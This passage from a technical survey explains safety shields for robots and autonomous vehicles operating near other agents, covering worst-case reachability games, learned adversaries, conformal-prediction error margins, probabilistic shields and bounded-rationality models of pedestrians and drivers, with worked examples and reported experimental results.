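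In the road game, suppose a third car drives behind the follower, with the same top speed and the same limit on changes of speed. The follower and the third car both drive at speed 3, with a gap of 3 ahead of the follower and 0 behind it. The follower is safe against the leader alone only if it brakes, and safe against the third car alone only if it accelerates to 4, since the third car may do so too. Each check has a solution, but no action passes both. The shield could still choose the action that does best on its worst check, but that action would not be proven safe.

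If the leader stops for good and the third car keeps coming, the follower eventually gets hit, however large the gaps were at the start. The safe set of the joint game is therefore empty, even though each pairwise game has a large one. Brorholt and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their line of cars, and it arises wherever the shielded agent can be surrounded. A sideways exit, such as an empty lane, may restore part of the safe set, but only if no other agent can reach the exit first.

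A fallback action can also endanger agents that are not hostile. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) describes three robots under central control, the middle one of which is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on its right will run into it. Separate pairwise checks would not detect this problem, because each covers only one of the dangers to the middle robot. A simple shield treats the team as a single machine and makes all three brake. The MAMPS method first simulates every robot following its learned policy. It switches only the robots that could not recover to the fallback, then simulates again, because the switch may have endangered others. In the example, the middle and right-hand robots brake and the left-hand one continues. If the procedure cannot make progress, every robot brakes. The method keeps the team safe and avoids needless braking, but it must control all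 the robots, so it does not protect against agents outside the team.

### Where exact computation stops

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call the availability of numerical tools a major practical attraction of the approach. Those tools store V on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million values, which any laptop can hold. Six need a trillion values, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and seven need 400 terabytes. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005 that problems with up to three dimensions ran interactively and that four or five were slow but feasible. The limit has risen only a little since then. Ganai and colleagues report in their 2024 survey that engineers have deployed the standard grid approach on systems with at most six dimensions.

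This limit is especially severe when there are other agents. Two cars with four state variables each have eight in total, which relative coordinates reduce to five, as in the examples by Leung and colleagues. A third car adds another four, making nine. In practice, the exact calculation can handle one other car but not two. Researchers have handled larger systems by splitting them into loosely connected parts or by assuming that their equations have a convenient form, but a system of closely interacting cars is hard to split.

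A neural network can represent V instead. The network's size depends on how complicated V is, not on the number of grid points. For the six-dimensional rocket, Borquez and colleagues trained a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at sampled states, which took about two hours on one graphics card. Reinforcement learning can handle many more dimensions. Ganai and colleagues list learned methods for systems with up to 112 dimensions, but those had no adversary. In the main works they classify, the largest problem with an adversary had ten dimensions.

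### Training a shield against a learned adversary

By 2026, researchers had included an adversary in high-dimensional problems. Oh and colleagues train three neural networks together for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. A controller proposes an action, an adversary receives that action and responds with a push, and a critic estimates the safety value of the two together. They train the critic to satisfy a discounted version of the discrete recursion, the controller to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary to lower it. The adversary learns faster than the controller so that its pushes stay close to the best reply.

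An adversary trained against one controller may be effective only against that controller. Because the shield has to evaluate many kinds of proposed actions, Oh and colleagues train a second adversary against many controllers saved from different training runs. In operation, the shield uses this adversary to generate a reply to the proposed action, then uses the critic to evaluate only that reply. This replaces a search over every possible push, which would take too long.

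In the experiment, the adversary could push any part of the robot's torso in any direction with up to 50 newtons of force, and a trial failed if the torso came too close to the ground. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials without a shield, in 38% with a least-restrictive shield, and in 100% with a shield that limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The improvement is impressive for a system with far too many dimensions to solve on a grid. However, the trials used the same learned adversary that the successful shield uses to check actions, so they do not show what a cleverer opponent could do.

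The exact guarantee no longer holds, because it requires the true minimum over w, and a trained adversary provides only the worst reply it has found. If it misses a more harmful one, the shield approves an unsafe action without warning. Oh and colleagues prove a weaker result, which covers only adversaries with network parameters close to the trained one's and assumes that the trained one is the worst among them. They suggest checking the networks after training, either with statistical tests or by simulating ahead while the robot is running.

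Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, check safe sets statistically. Their network takes a map of obstacles and outputs V directly, so a robot can update its safe set as it discovers new obstacles. To certify a candidate set, they draw N random states from it, simulate the fallback from each, and count the failures, allowing for the largest deviation the disturbance could cause. If there are no failures and (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, then at least a fraction 1 − ε of the set is safe, with confidence 1 − β. For example, 688 simulations without a failure certify at least 99% of the set with 99.9% confidence.

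The remaining 1% may matter more than it seems, because the certificate applies to states drawn at random. If the other agent can steer the system into the uncertified part of the set, the probability of failure could be much higher than 1%. Such a certificate seems adequate against obstacles and wind, but much less so against an opponent that deliberately looks for weaknesses.

### An adversary restricted by data

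An adversary with too much freedom produces a useless shield, an effect that Seo and Bajcsy (2026) measured in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. Their robot arm works from camera images and uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will develop in a compressed internal representation. The adversary changes these predictions for the worse, but it has to stay within a certain distance of the original prediction and must not produce scenes unlike any in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction, a statistical method that the next section explains, so that the permitted set has a chosen probability of covering what really happens.

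They first tested the method on a simulated car whose true safe set they could compute. With the calibrated limits, the shield wrongly treated 2.3% of the safe states as unsafe and missed 6.6% of the unsafe ones. When they doubled the permitted distance, the shield rejected 73.3% of the safe states and missed 0.7% of the unsafe ones. When they halved it, the shield rejected 0.1% of the safe states and missed 27.1% of the unsafe ones. The size of W trades these two types of error against each other, and in this case a factor of two in either direction greatly increased one of them.

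In a simulated task, the arm slid one block onto another without knowing the block's weight or friction. With one of the task controllers, it succeeded in 44% of runs without a shield and in 73% with the calibrated shield. When the adversary could produce implausible scenes, the arm never succeeded and still failed in 43% of runs. With the same unrestricted adversary but the weight and friction fixed, the arm never failed but also never finished the task. On a real arm that served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, the calibrated shield reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

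The adversary in these experiments represents friction and gaps in the robot's knowledge, not another agent. The construction would also work for another agent, but the set W would then contain only behaviour similar to that in the data. The guarantee would become probabilistic and depend on the forecast, and a malicious agent could break it by behaving in a way nobody had recorded.

### Does a worst-case shield interfere only at the edge?

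One defence of the worst-case assumption is that pessimism about other agents matters only near the edge of the safe set. The three false alarms in 1,600 air traffic cases support this argument, as does the road game at large gaps, where both shields allow the follower any action.

Pessimism is harder to defend in heavy traffic, as the road game shows. Suppose the leader actually drives at a steady speed of 3. A follower with the worst-case shield can match that speed only if it leaves 6 empty cells, whereas one that relies on the leader to keep advancing needs 3. If each car is one cell long, the road carries one car per 7 cells instead of one per 4, which cuts traffic flow by 43%. A real car cannot stop instantly, so a physically accurate worst case would reduce the flow less. In crowds the effect can be more extreme, and a robot may find no acceptable action except standing still, which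 roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Waiting until V reaches zero to switch is also risky. The proof for the least-restrictive shield assumes that it can switch at exactly that moment, but a computer checks the state only at intervals. Between checks the system can cross into the unsafe set, and by then even the best fallback may be too late. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) simulated a small robot driving among four round obstacles under a controller that ignores them. With checks every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the least-restrictive shield kept only 5 to 11 runs out of 100 free of collisions.

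Borquez's remedy is to apply the fallback also in states from which worst-case inputs from the robot's own controller could lead into the unsafe set before the next check. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. The remaining collisions were shallow, with a median depth of 6 to 16 mm. Borquez attributes them to V, which is still computed as if control were continuous. The depths are smaller than the 2 cm grid spacing, so numerical error may also have contributed. Together with the 38% safety rate of the last-moment shield on the four-legged robot, these results suggest that practical shields have to act some distance before the edge of the unsafe set. They then interfere more often than the theory requires, which weakens the argument that the pessimism is harmless.

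The worst-case game is also overconservative because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, it allows unknown quantities to change abruptly at any time, even when they are actually constant or change slowly. In Hu's example, W has to include the movements of both a pedestrian and a Segway rider, so the game protects the car from a person who can switch between the two at any moment, whichever is more dangerous. No real person can do this, but the equation allows it because W does not depend on what the other agent has done before.

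## Forecasting other agents with a measured error margin

A forecast-based shield uses the other agent's recent behavior. A trajectory predictor, usually a neural network trained on recorded movements, takes a pedestrian's recent positions and outputs the likely positions over the next few seconds. This forecast is a single path that the pedestrian will almost never follow exactly, so the shield needs to add an error margin to get the assumed action set W. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives this margin from past prediction errors, with a coverage probability that the designer chooses. It works with any predictor and does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution.

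### From prediction errors to a safety constraint

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds measured error margins into a robot's motion planner. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only one margin.

Engineers first divide their recorded runs into two groups. They train the predictor on one group and keep the other, the calibration runs, to measure its errors. (Errors on the training runs would be misleadingly small.) For each calibration run i they compare the forecast positions ŷₜ with the true positions yₜ and note the largest error at any time:

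sᵢ = max over t of ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

They then choose a failure rate α, sort the N errors from smallest to largest, and use the k-th as the margin r, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The shielded agent's plan must stay at least r from every forecast position, plus whatever gap b the designer wants between the two agents:

‖xₜ − ŷₜ‖ ≥ r + b for every t

If the other agent stays within r of its forecast, the true gap is at least b. W therefore contains only the movements that keep the other agent within r of the forecast. The shield rejects an action if no plan that begins with that action meets the constraint.

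With 99 calibration runs and a failure rate of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so r is the 95th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. It exceeds r only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%.

The 0.9 m margin in the pedestrian crossing example could come from 99 recordings of people standing at the kerb, with a predictor that expects them to stay there. In that case, 95 of them moved at most 0.9 m within 1.5 s, and the other four moved at least that far. The margin would be the same whether those four took one long step or ran across the road.

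A 5% failure rate requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer runs k is larger than N and no finite margin exists. A 1% rate requires at least 99 runs, and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999.

Lindemann and colleagues originally computed a separate margin for each future time step, so the margin can grow as the forecast gets less reliable. To cover T steps at once, they divide the failure rate by T. A 5% rate over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 runs. Using the largest error in each run avoids this division, but it makes the margin for the next instant as wide as the margin for the last one. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, let the margin vary by time step without dividing the failure rate. They divide each error by a scaling constant for its time step before taking the maximum.

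The error margins for times far ahead can still be so large that no plan satisfies the constraint. Lindemann and colleagues reduce this problem by replanning at every step with a new forecast. The safety guarantee holds only if the planner finds a valid plan at every step, so a shield needs a fallback action for steps where it finds none.

### What the margin guarantees

The proof requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means shuffling the runs would not change the probability of the data. Independent recordings from the same crossing under the same conditions meet this requirement, but recordings from a different crossing may not. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's driving does not change how people move, an assumption a later section examines.

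Even when the runs are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over everyone and does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular person. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a margin that covers every adult but only half of the children still achieves 95% coverage.

The 95% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, the true coverage of the resulting margin is typically about two percentage points above or below 95%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter rule that subtracts √(ln(1/β) / 2N) from α, where β is the acceptable probability of an unlucky calibration set. If α and β are both 5%, this rule needs at least 600 runs to give a finite margin.

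A 5% failure rate would be far too high for road traffic if every failure caused a crash. If a car passed a thousand pedestrians, about fifty of them would leave the margin on average. Most would probably do so harmlessly, by stepping away from the road or moving after the car had passed, but the guarantee does not cover any pedestrian who leaves the margin.

### A rare behaviour missing from the data

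Suppose one person in 500 at the crossing suddenly runs into the road. The probability that 99 recordings contain no such case is 0.998⁹⁹, or about 82%. The engineers would then most likely calculate r = 0.9 m from data in which nobody runs.

A car travelling at 10 m/s may therefore pass a child standing 2 m from its path without slowing down. If the child starts running at 2.5 m/s when the car is 5 m from the crossing, the child reaches the car's path after 0.8 s. The car is then on the crossing, whether or not it braked. The 95% guarantee still holds, because one case in 500 is well within the permitted 5%.

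Recording the behaviour may not change the margin. If one of the 99 recordings showed a child running 3 m, that error would be the largest of the 99, but the margin would still be the 95th smallest error. The margin is sure to reflect a behaviour this rare only if α is below 0.2%, which takes at least 500 runs. Outside a school, where many more children might run, the old recordings are no longer exchangeable with what the car meets, so even the average guarantee fails.

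I think this is the main weakness of the method for protecting people, since the dangerous behaviours are often the rare ones.

### Margins for a changed environment

Rahaman and colleagues study changes unrelated to the robot, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. They use robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the margin r to cover every distribution of errors within a stated distance of the calibration data. In one version, the designer assumes that the change alters the error by at most ε in all but a fraction ρ of runs. The method then sets r to a higher-ranked calibration error plus ε. With 99 runs, a 5% failure rate, ρ = 2% and ε = 0.2 m, the margin is the 98th smallest error plus 0.2 m. If ρ is above 3%, 99 runs are too few for any finite margin.

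A large enlargement would make the robot too cautious. Rahaman and colleagues therefore train a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for the conditions the robot observes, so that the enlargement only has to cover the difference between synthetic and real errors. They tested this on a simulated car in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. Across ten test settings, the other agents headed for goals that were shifted sideways by increasing amounts. They trained the model on five of these settings, and it identified the current one from the other agents' sideways speed.

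The target was 90% coverage. With an ordinary margin from the original setting, a car that committed to one plan at the start often violated its safety constraint. Synthetic errors without the robust enlargement also led to violations. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had dropped. Both robust versions kept the target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten settings. Planning took about 42 ms per step without the synthetic data and up to half a second with it, long enough for a car at 10 m/s to travel 5 m.

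The result is encouraging for moderate changes, but four of the five unseen settings lay between two that the model was trained on. The bound on the change is also an assumption about other agents. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it using some data from the new setting or, if there are none, data from the most similar known settings. Neither estimate would be reliable for a kind of change that nobody has recorded.

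### Margins that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin as the robot observes its own errors. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use it in a planner for a drone that has to avoid a flying frisbee. The planner has a working failure rate αₜ, which it updates after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ)

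Here α is the target failure rate, η is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The planner takes the next margin from its list of recent errors, using αₜ₊₁ as the failure rate. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which tends to widen the margin. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

This method doesn't need separate calibration data or assume exchangeability. Its guarantee holds however the other agents' behaviour changes, including in response to the robot. If the working rate starts at 5%, the average coverage over the first T steps is at least 95% minus 6/T, which is 89% after 100 steps and 94.4% after 1,000.

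However, the guarantee covers only this long-run average. The rule widens the margin only after a miss, which may already be a collision. In 1,000 steps with 95% coverage, all 50 misses could occur in the few seconds when a pedestrian is crossing in front of the robot. A long period without misses can make this worse, because each success raises the working rate and the robot may then meet the next surprise with a smaller margin. Six misses in a row from the starting rate of 5% would require an infinite margin.

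Dixit and colleagues prove coverage only for forecasts one step ahead. A planner that looks six steps ahead must wait six steps to learn whether a forecast was right. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive margins to build shields during operation for robots that cannot observe everything relevant.

### Conformal risk control for robots among people

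The error margin can also depend on the situation. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the safety condition instead of to the person's position. The shield enforces a control barrier condition, like the one in the previous section that lets the safety margin shrink only gradually. Because the shield evaluates this condition with a predicted human action, the result contains an error. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest error margin that keeps the average amount by which this error exceeds the margin below a set level. A small neural network then learns which error margin suits each situation, so that the robot leaves more room when the person is hard to predict.

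They tested the method in five simulated crowd scenarios, with 100 runs of each. A generative model trained on recordings of real pedestrians controlled the people.

| Method | Collisions | Safety violations | Robot reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition with no margin for human behaviour | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin that depends on the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
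| Sampling-based planner without a guarantee | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

A safety violation means the robot broke the safety condition, which did not always lead to a collision. In 100 simpler runs, one person approached the robot head-on and passed at random on the left or right. The situation-dependent margin reduced collisions from 16% to 2%, and the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs. With the fixed margin, the robot never collided but reached its goal in only 14% of runs.

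The varying margin is clearly the better compromise, but a violation rate of 53.2% looks very far from the intended safety level of 99%. Part of the difference may arise because the guarantee applies to each time step, not to a whole run. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, 55% of runs lasting 80 steps, the length of the head-on encounters, would include at least one failure. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot does not quite meet the 99% target and attribute this to errors in the network that estimates the margin. They add that the method will do worse if people behave differently from those in the training data.

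### Probabilistic shields for reinforcement learning

A probabilistic shield uses a model that gives a probability for each move the other agents might make, instead of drawing a margin around one forecast. It calculates how likely each of the shielded agent's actions is to end in harm, and blocks those that are too risky. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues developed an early version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts.

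They first watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it made each move, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. These frequencies became the ghost's move probabilities in any larger maze. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in such models, then found the risk of each action. This is the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the next ten steps if Pac-Man plays as safely as possible afterwards. An action with risk p is allowed if

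δ · p ≤ p*

where p* is the risk of the safest available action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a 2% risk and δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. Because the threshold is relative, at least one action always passes. On the other hand, if the safest action has a 30% risk, the same shield allows 60%.

During 300 training games against one ghost, the learner won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. The shield raised its win rate from 4% to 40% against two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% against three. Against four ghosts the learner never won either way, although its scores were higher with the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps of lookahead are not enough to avoid being encircled by three or four ghosts. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately, which can miss an encirclement and may have contributed to the losses.

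Later work made these shields easier to use. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates risks during operation, so the agent can work in larger environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the probability model directly from a simulated grid world and masks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. The tool saves a lot of work when a simulator defines the probabilities, but nobody has such a definition for real pedestrians.

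*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) learns the probabilities while the agent trains. The model gives each probability an interval that narrows as data accumulate. If the risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it. A robust shield may block the actions it needs data about, so in 5% of training steps the agent ignores the shield and picks at random from all actions.

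They repeated each experiment 100 times in five simulated environments. In four of these the hazards do not move, and most versions of the shield had good enough estimates after one or two updates. In the fifth, an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, and learning the other aircraft's behaviour took more data. With the standard robust shield, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% limit. Several things can cause such an excess. The shield considers only future risk at each step, so small risks can add up over an episode. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one. It can also keep the agent on the first tolerable route it finds, because less explored routes have wider intervals and therefore look more dangerous.

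The length of the lookahead can matter more than the quality of the estimates. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, and always safe when it was 100 steps or more.

These models also handle rare behaviours poorly. The counting method of Jansen and colleagues assigns zero probability to any move that never occurs in the training data, so the shield offers no protection against it. Brorholt and colleagues assign a positive probability to every move that the designer has listed as possible, even if nobody has observed it, but their shield still treats unlisted moves as impossible.

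### Gaussian-process models of other agents' policies

Counting moves works best when there are few distinct situations. For situations that vary continuously, one can use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown quantity at every point, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the observations. In *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh use one to estimate the reward at each place. They assume that all agents want the same rewards and tend to choose more valuable actions, with some randomness and some preference for places they know little about. The method infers the strength of these tendencies from each agent's past moves and then predicts that agent's next move. The shielded agent considers only actions with at least a 70% probability of avoiding joint harm, such as a collision, by a conservative estimate. If there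 are none, it takes the safest action available.

In one simulation, a rover shared 100 square metres of Martian terrain with 19 others that did not try to avoid collisions. The method was safer than all the alternatives tested and earned more reward than the other reward-seeking learners. When the goal was exploration, it visited slightly fewer new places than a method designed for a single agent. In a second simulation, two quadcopters had to carry an object without drifting too far apart, and the method again did better than a learner that was simply penalized for unsafe states.

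Shared rewards are a plausible assumption for a team of rovers but much less so for strangers in traffic, who have different destinations. The method also looks only one step ahead, so an agent using it can enter a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

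## Models of people who choose imperfectly

A designer can predict a person's movements by assuming that the person has a goal, such as reaching a door, and pursues it fairly well but not perfectly. Economists and psychologists call this bounded rationality. People usually choose good options, but limits on their perception, attention and thinking sometimes make them miss the best one. Unlike a predictor trained on recordings of past movement, this kind of model needs few recordings or none, because the designer can list the places the person might be heading for.

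### The Boltzmann model

Roboticists mostly use the Boltzmann model. Write Q(x, w) for the value to the person of taking action w in state x. The probability that they choose w is proportional to exp(β × value):

P(w | x) = exp(β Q(x, w)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, w′))

The sum runs over all available actions w′, and β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the better ones.

If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the agent chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. This probability depends only on the product of β and the value gap, so a β from a model that measures value in metres cannot be compared with one from a model that uses seconds.

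The formula goes back to Luce's axiom of choice, which concerns clearly different options, and it handles similar options badly. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. For a second group, they added two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. A shield's designer decides how finely to divide a person's possible movements, and that decision changes the probabilities the model predicts.

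### Reading confidence from a person's steps

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the Boltzmann model in a planner for a small quadcopter that crosses a room where someone is walking. The value of each step the person could take is minus the length of the shortest route to their goal that begins with that step. β traditionally describes how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person who seems to choose badly may want something the model leaves out.

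The robot does not know β, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each of about ten possible values. After each step it observes, it multiplies the probability of each β by the probability of that step under that β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the two-action example, suppose the robot considers only β = 0 and β = 3 and starts with 50% on each. The worse action has probability 50% under β = 0 and 4.7% under β = 3, so if the person takes it, the robot's belief in β = 3 falls to 9%. If the person takes the better action, the belief rises only to 66%. A bad choice therefore lowers the belief more than a good one raises it, and after one bad choice, it takes four good ones in a row to bring the belief back above 50%.

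The robot then applies the Boltzmann formula repeatedly to find the probability of each future position, averaging over its belief. The forecast is a narrow path to the goal when confidence is high and spreads out in all directions when it is low. For each moment of a candidate plan, the planner adds up the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision, allowing for the furthest the quadcopter could stray from its plan. It rejects the plan if this probability exceeds 1% at any moment.

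Fisac and colleagues approximate the risk of a whole plan by the risk at its riskiest moment. This tends to underestimate the total, because small risks can add up. The heavy overlap between risks at neighbouring moments limits the error, and they rely on constant replanning to catch a growing risk in time.

A 2018 test of the method replayed 48 motion-captured walks by 16 people against a simulated quadcopter, and compared the method with planners that kept β fixed at 0.05 or at 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three planners did about equally well. In a second setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and finished sooner than the other two, both of which came closer to the person. In the third, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three robots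 kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. Because the walks were replayed, the test could not check the model's assumption that people do not react to the robot.

Those early systems were too slow for fast robots or groups of people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics card and can update one person's forecast 125 times a second. Their robot patrolled a room of about 10 by 5 metres with up to five people walking in it. At first the forecasts filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers ruled out fast movement by anyone the camera detected as standing still. This frees a lot of space, but the forecast then misses a standing person who suddenly starts to run.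 Lu and colleagues also report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour.

### From probabilities to an assumed action set

A shield that solves a safety game needs an assumed action set W instead of probabilities. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, obtain one by dropping unlikely actions:

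W(x) = { w : P(w | x) ≥ δ }

Here P is the average over the robot's current belief, and the designer picks the threshold δ. The robot treats every remaining action as equally possible. In the two-action example with δ = 10%, W contains both actions when β is below about 2.2 and only the better one when β is above that.

This makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the model, because the probabilities only have to fall on the right side of the threshold. According to Bansal and colleagues, the forecast covers every state the person can reach through actions that have probability δ or more under their true intention, provided all those actions also have probability δ or more under the robot's belief. It does not cover a person who does something unlikely even given their own intentions.

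The threshold has to suit the number of actions. Lu and colleagues give each person 96 possible actions, so at β = 0 each has a probability of about 1%. A threshold of 2% would therefore leave W empty when the robot's predictions are least certain. The similar-options problem also affects the threshold. In the route experiment, a threshold of 25% would have excluded the left-hand route, even though 41% of people took it.

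Since W depends on the belief, the unsafe set has to change whenever confidence does, and re-solving the equations takes too long for a moving car. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do most of the computation in advance. They start from Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve. They divide the curve's variance by β, which is 1 at full confidence and 0.03 at the lowest, and keep only a central interval of the result. A second neural network, trained beforehand, takes the endpoints of such intervals and returns every position the other car could reach within three seconds. Checking the plan against a new unsafe set takes about 4 milliseconds.

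Nakamura and Bansal tested confidence tracking on two recorded scenes that Trajectron++ predicts badly. In one, a car makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the shielded car approaches at 21 m/s. With confidence tracking, the shielded car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and stopped with moderate braking. Without it, the car detected the danger only at 10 m, braked as hard as it could and still crashed. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the shielded car detected the danger at 48 m with confidence tracking and 6 m without it. Two extra seconds of warning is a large gain, but Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand on these same two scenes, so the result shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

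### People who reason about the shielded agent

In the models so far, the person's values do not depend on what the robot might do. Real drivers and pedestrians think about what an approaching car might do, and game theory has two main ways to model this without assuming perfect reasoning.

In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action depends on how likely the others are to take each of theirs. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities that are consistent for everyone at once. Take the two cars at the single-lane bridge again, and suppose that waiting is worth 0, driving on is worth 1 if the other car waits, and driving on is worth −3 if both do. If the other car drives on with probability p, driving on is worth (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p. When both drivers are alike, p must satisfy

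p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 4p)))

The solution is 50% at β = 0, 38% at β = 1 and 31% at β = 3. As β grows, it approaches 25%, which is a Nash equilibrium, where no perfectly rational driver could do better by being the only one to change strategy. Even at 25%, both cars drive onto the bridge in about 6% of encounters.

Level-k reasoning assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 driver does not think about others and might, for example, always drive on. A level-1 driver expects others to be at level 0 and therefore waits. A level-2 driver expects others to wait and therefore drives on. *CHARMS* (2025) models each vehicle as assuming that the others reason one level below it, and justifies this with evidence that people are overconfident. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) reports that people in some experiments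 reasoned to level 3 at most. The model can go badly wrong when its assumption about levels is false. For example, if two level-2 drivers meet at the bridge, both drive on because each is certain that the other will wait.

*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) combines the two ideas in quantal level-k reasoning, in which each driver expects others to be one level lower and chooses a response with Boltzmann probabilities. A car cannot observe someone's level, so *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) infers a pedestrian's level and rationality from their movements, much as the quadcopter infers β. A person's level may also change. In the simulations of *Act to Reason* (2021), drivers who could switch level as traffic changed had far fewer collisions than those who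 could not.

Recent work uses these models to fill traffic simulators with realistic drivers. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, January 2026) computes quantal response equilibria for groups of four simulated vehicles. When tested on how well it predicted recorded human driving, it scored 2.83 bits of surprise per action, where lower is better. A method that assumes perfect rationality scored 3.44, and two level-k models scored 2.94 and 2.98. A method based on a generative model, with no game theory, came close to *EvoQRE* at 2.87. Realism is therefore a weak reason to prefer quantal response. Its main advantage may be that a single number, the rationality parameter, controls how the simulated drivers behave. Raising it from 2 to 15 cut the share of simulated scenes that came within three seconds of a collision from 34% to 8%.

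Their estimates of real drivers' rationality are more relevant to shields. The estimates averaged 7.2 overall, but about 9.1 for highway merges and 5.4 for left turns across traffic without a protected signal. A shield that used a fixed value from highway data would predict drivers' choices at junctions with too much confidence.

Pham and colleagues built a simulator, and the level-k works above model drivers or plan a car's movements, but a related model has been used inside a shield. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) assumes that in any encounter one driver leads and the other follows. The leader chooses a path expecting the follower to adapt to it, and the human driver picks among paths with Boltzmann probabilities. The robot car infers both the human's role and β. It drops every human path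 with a probability of 0.1% or less, takes the most extreme steering and acceleration among the remaining paths as the limits of W, and looks up a precomputed solution of the worst-case game for those limits.

In simulated roundabout merges with a human driver who followed the model, this shield overrode the planner about a fifth as often as a worst-case shield, which allowed for every physically possible action. On a highway, it did so about a third as often. With a distracted driver who did not react to anything, the shield's confidence in the model fell, and it intervened almost as often as the worst-case shield. Neither shield had a collision in these tests, which covered 20 encounters per condition. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate but kept the game model, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters.

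### A missing goal, a careful person and a change of mind

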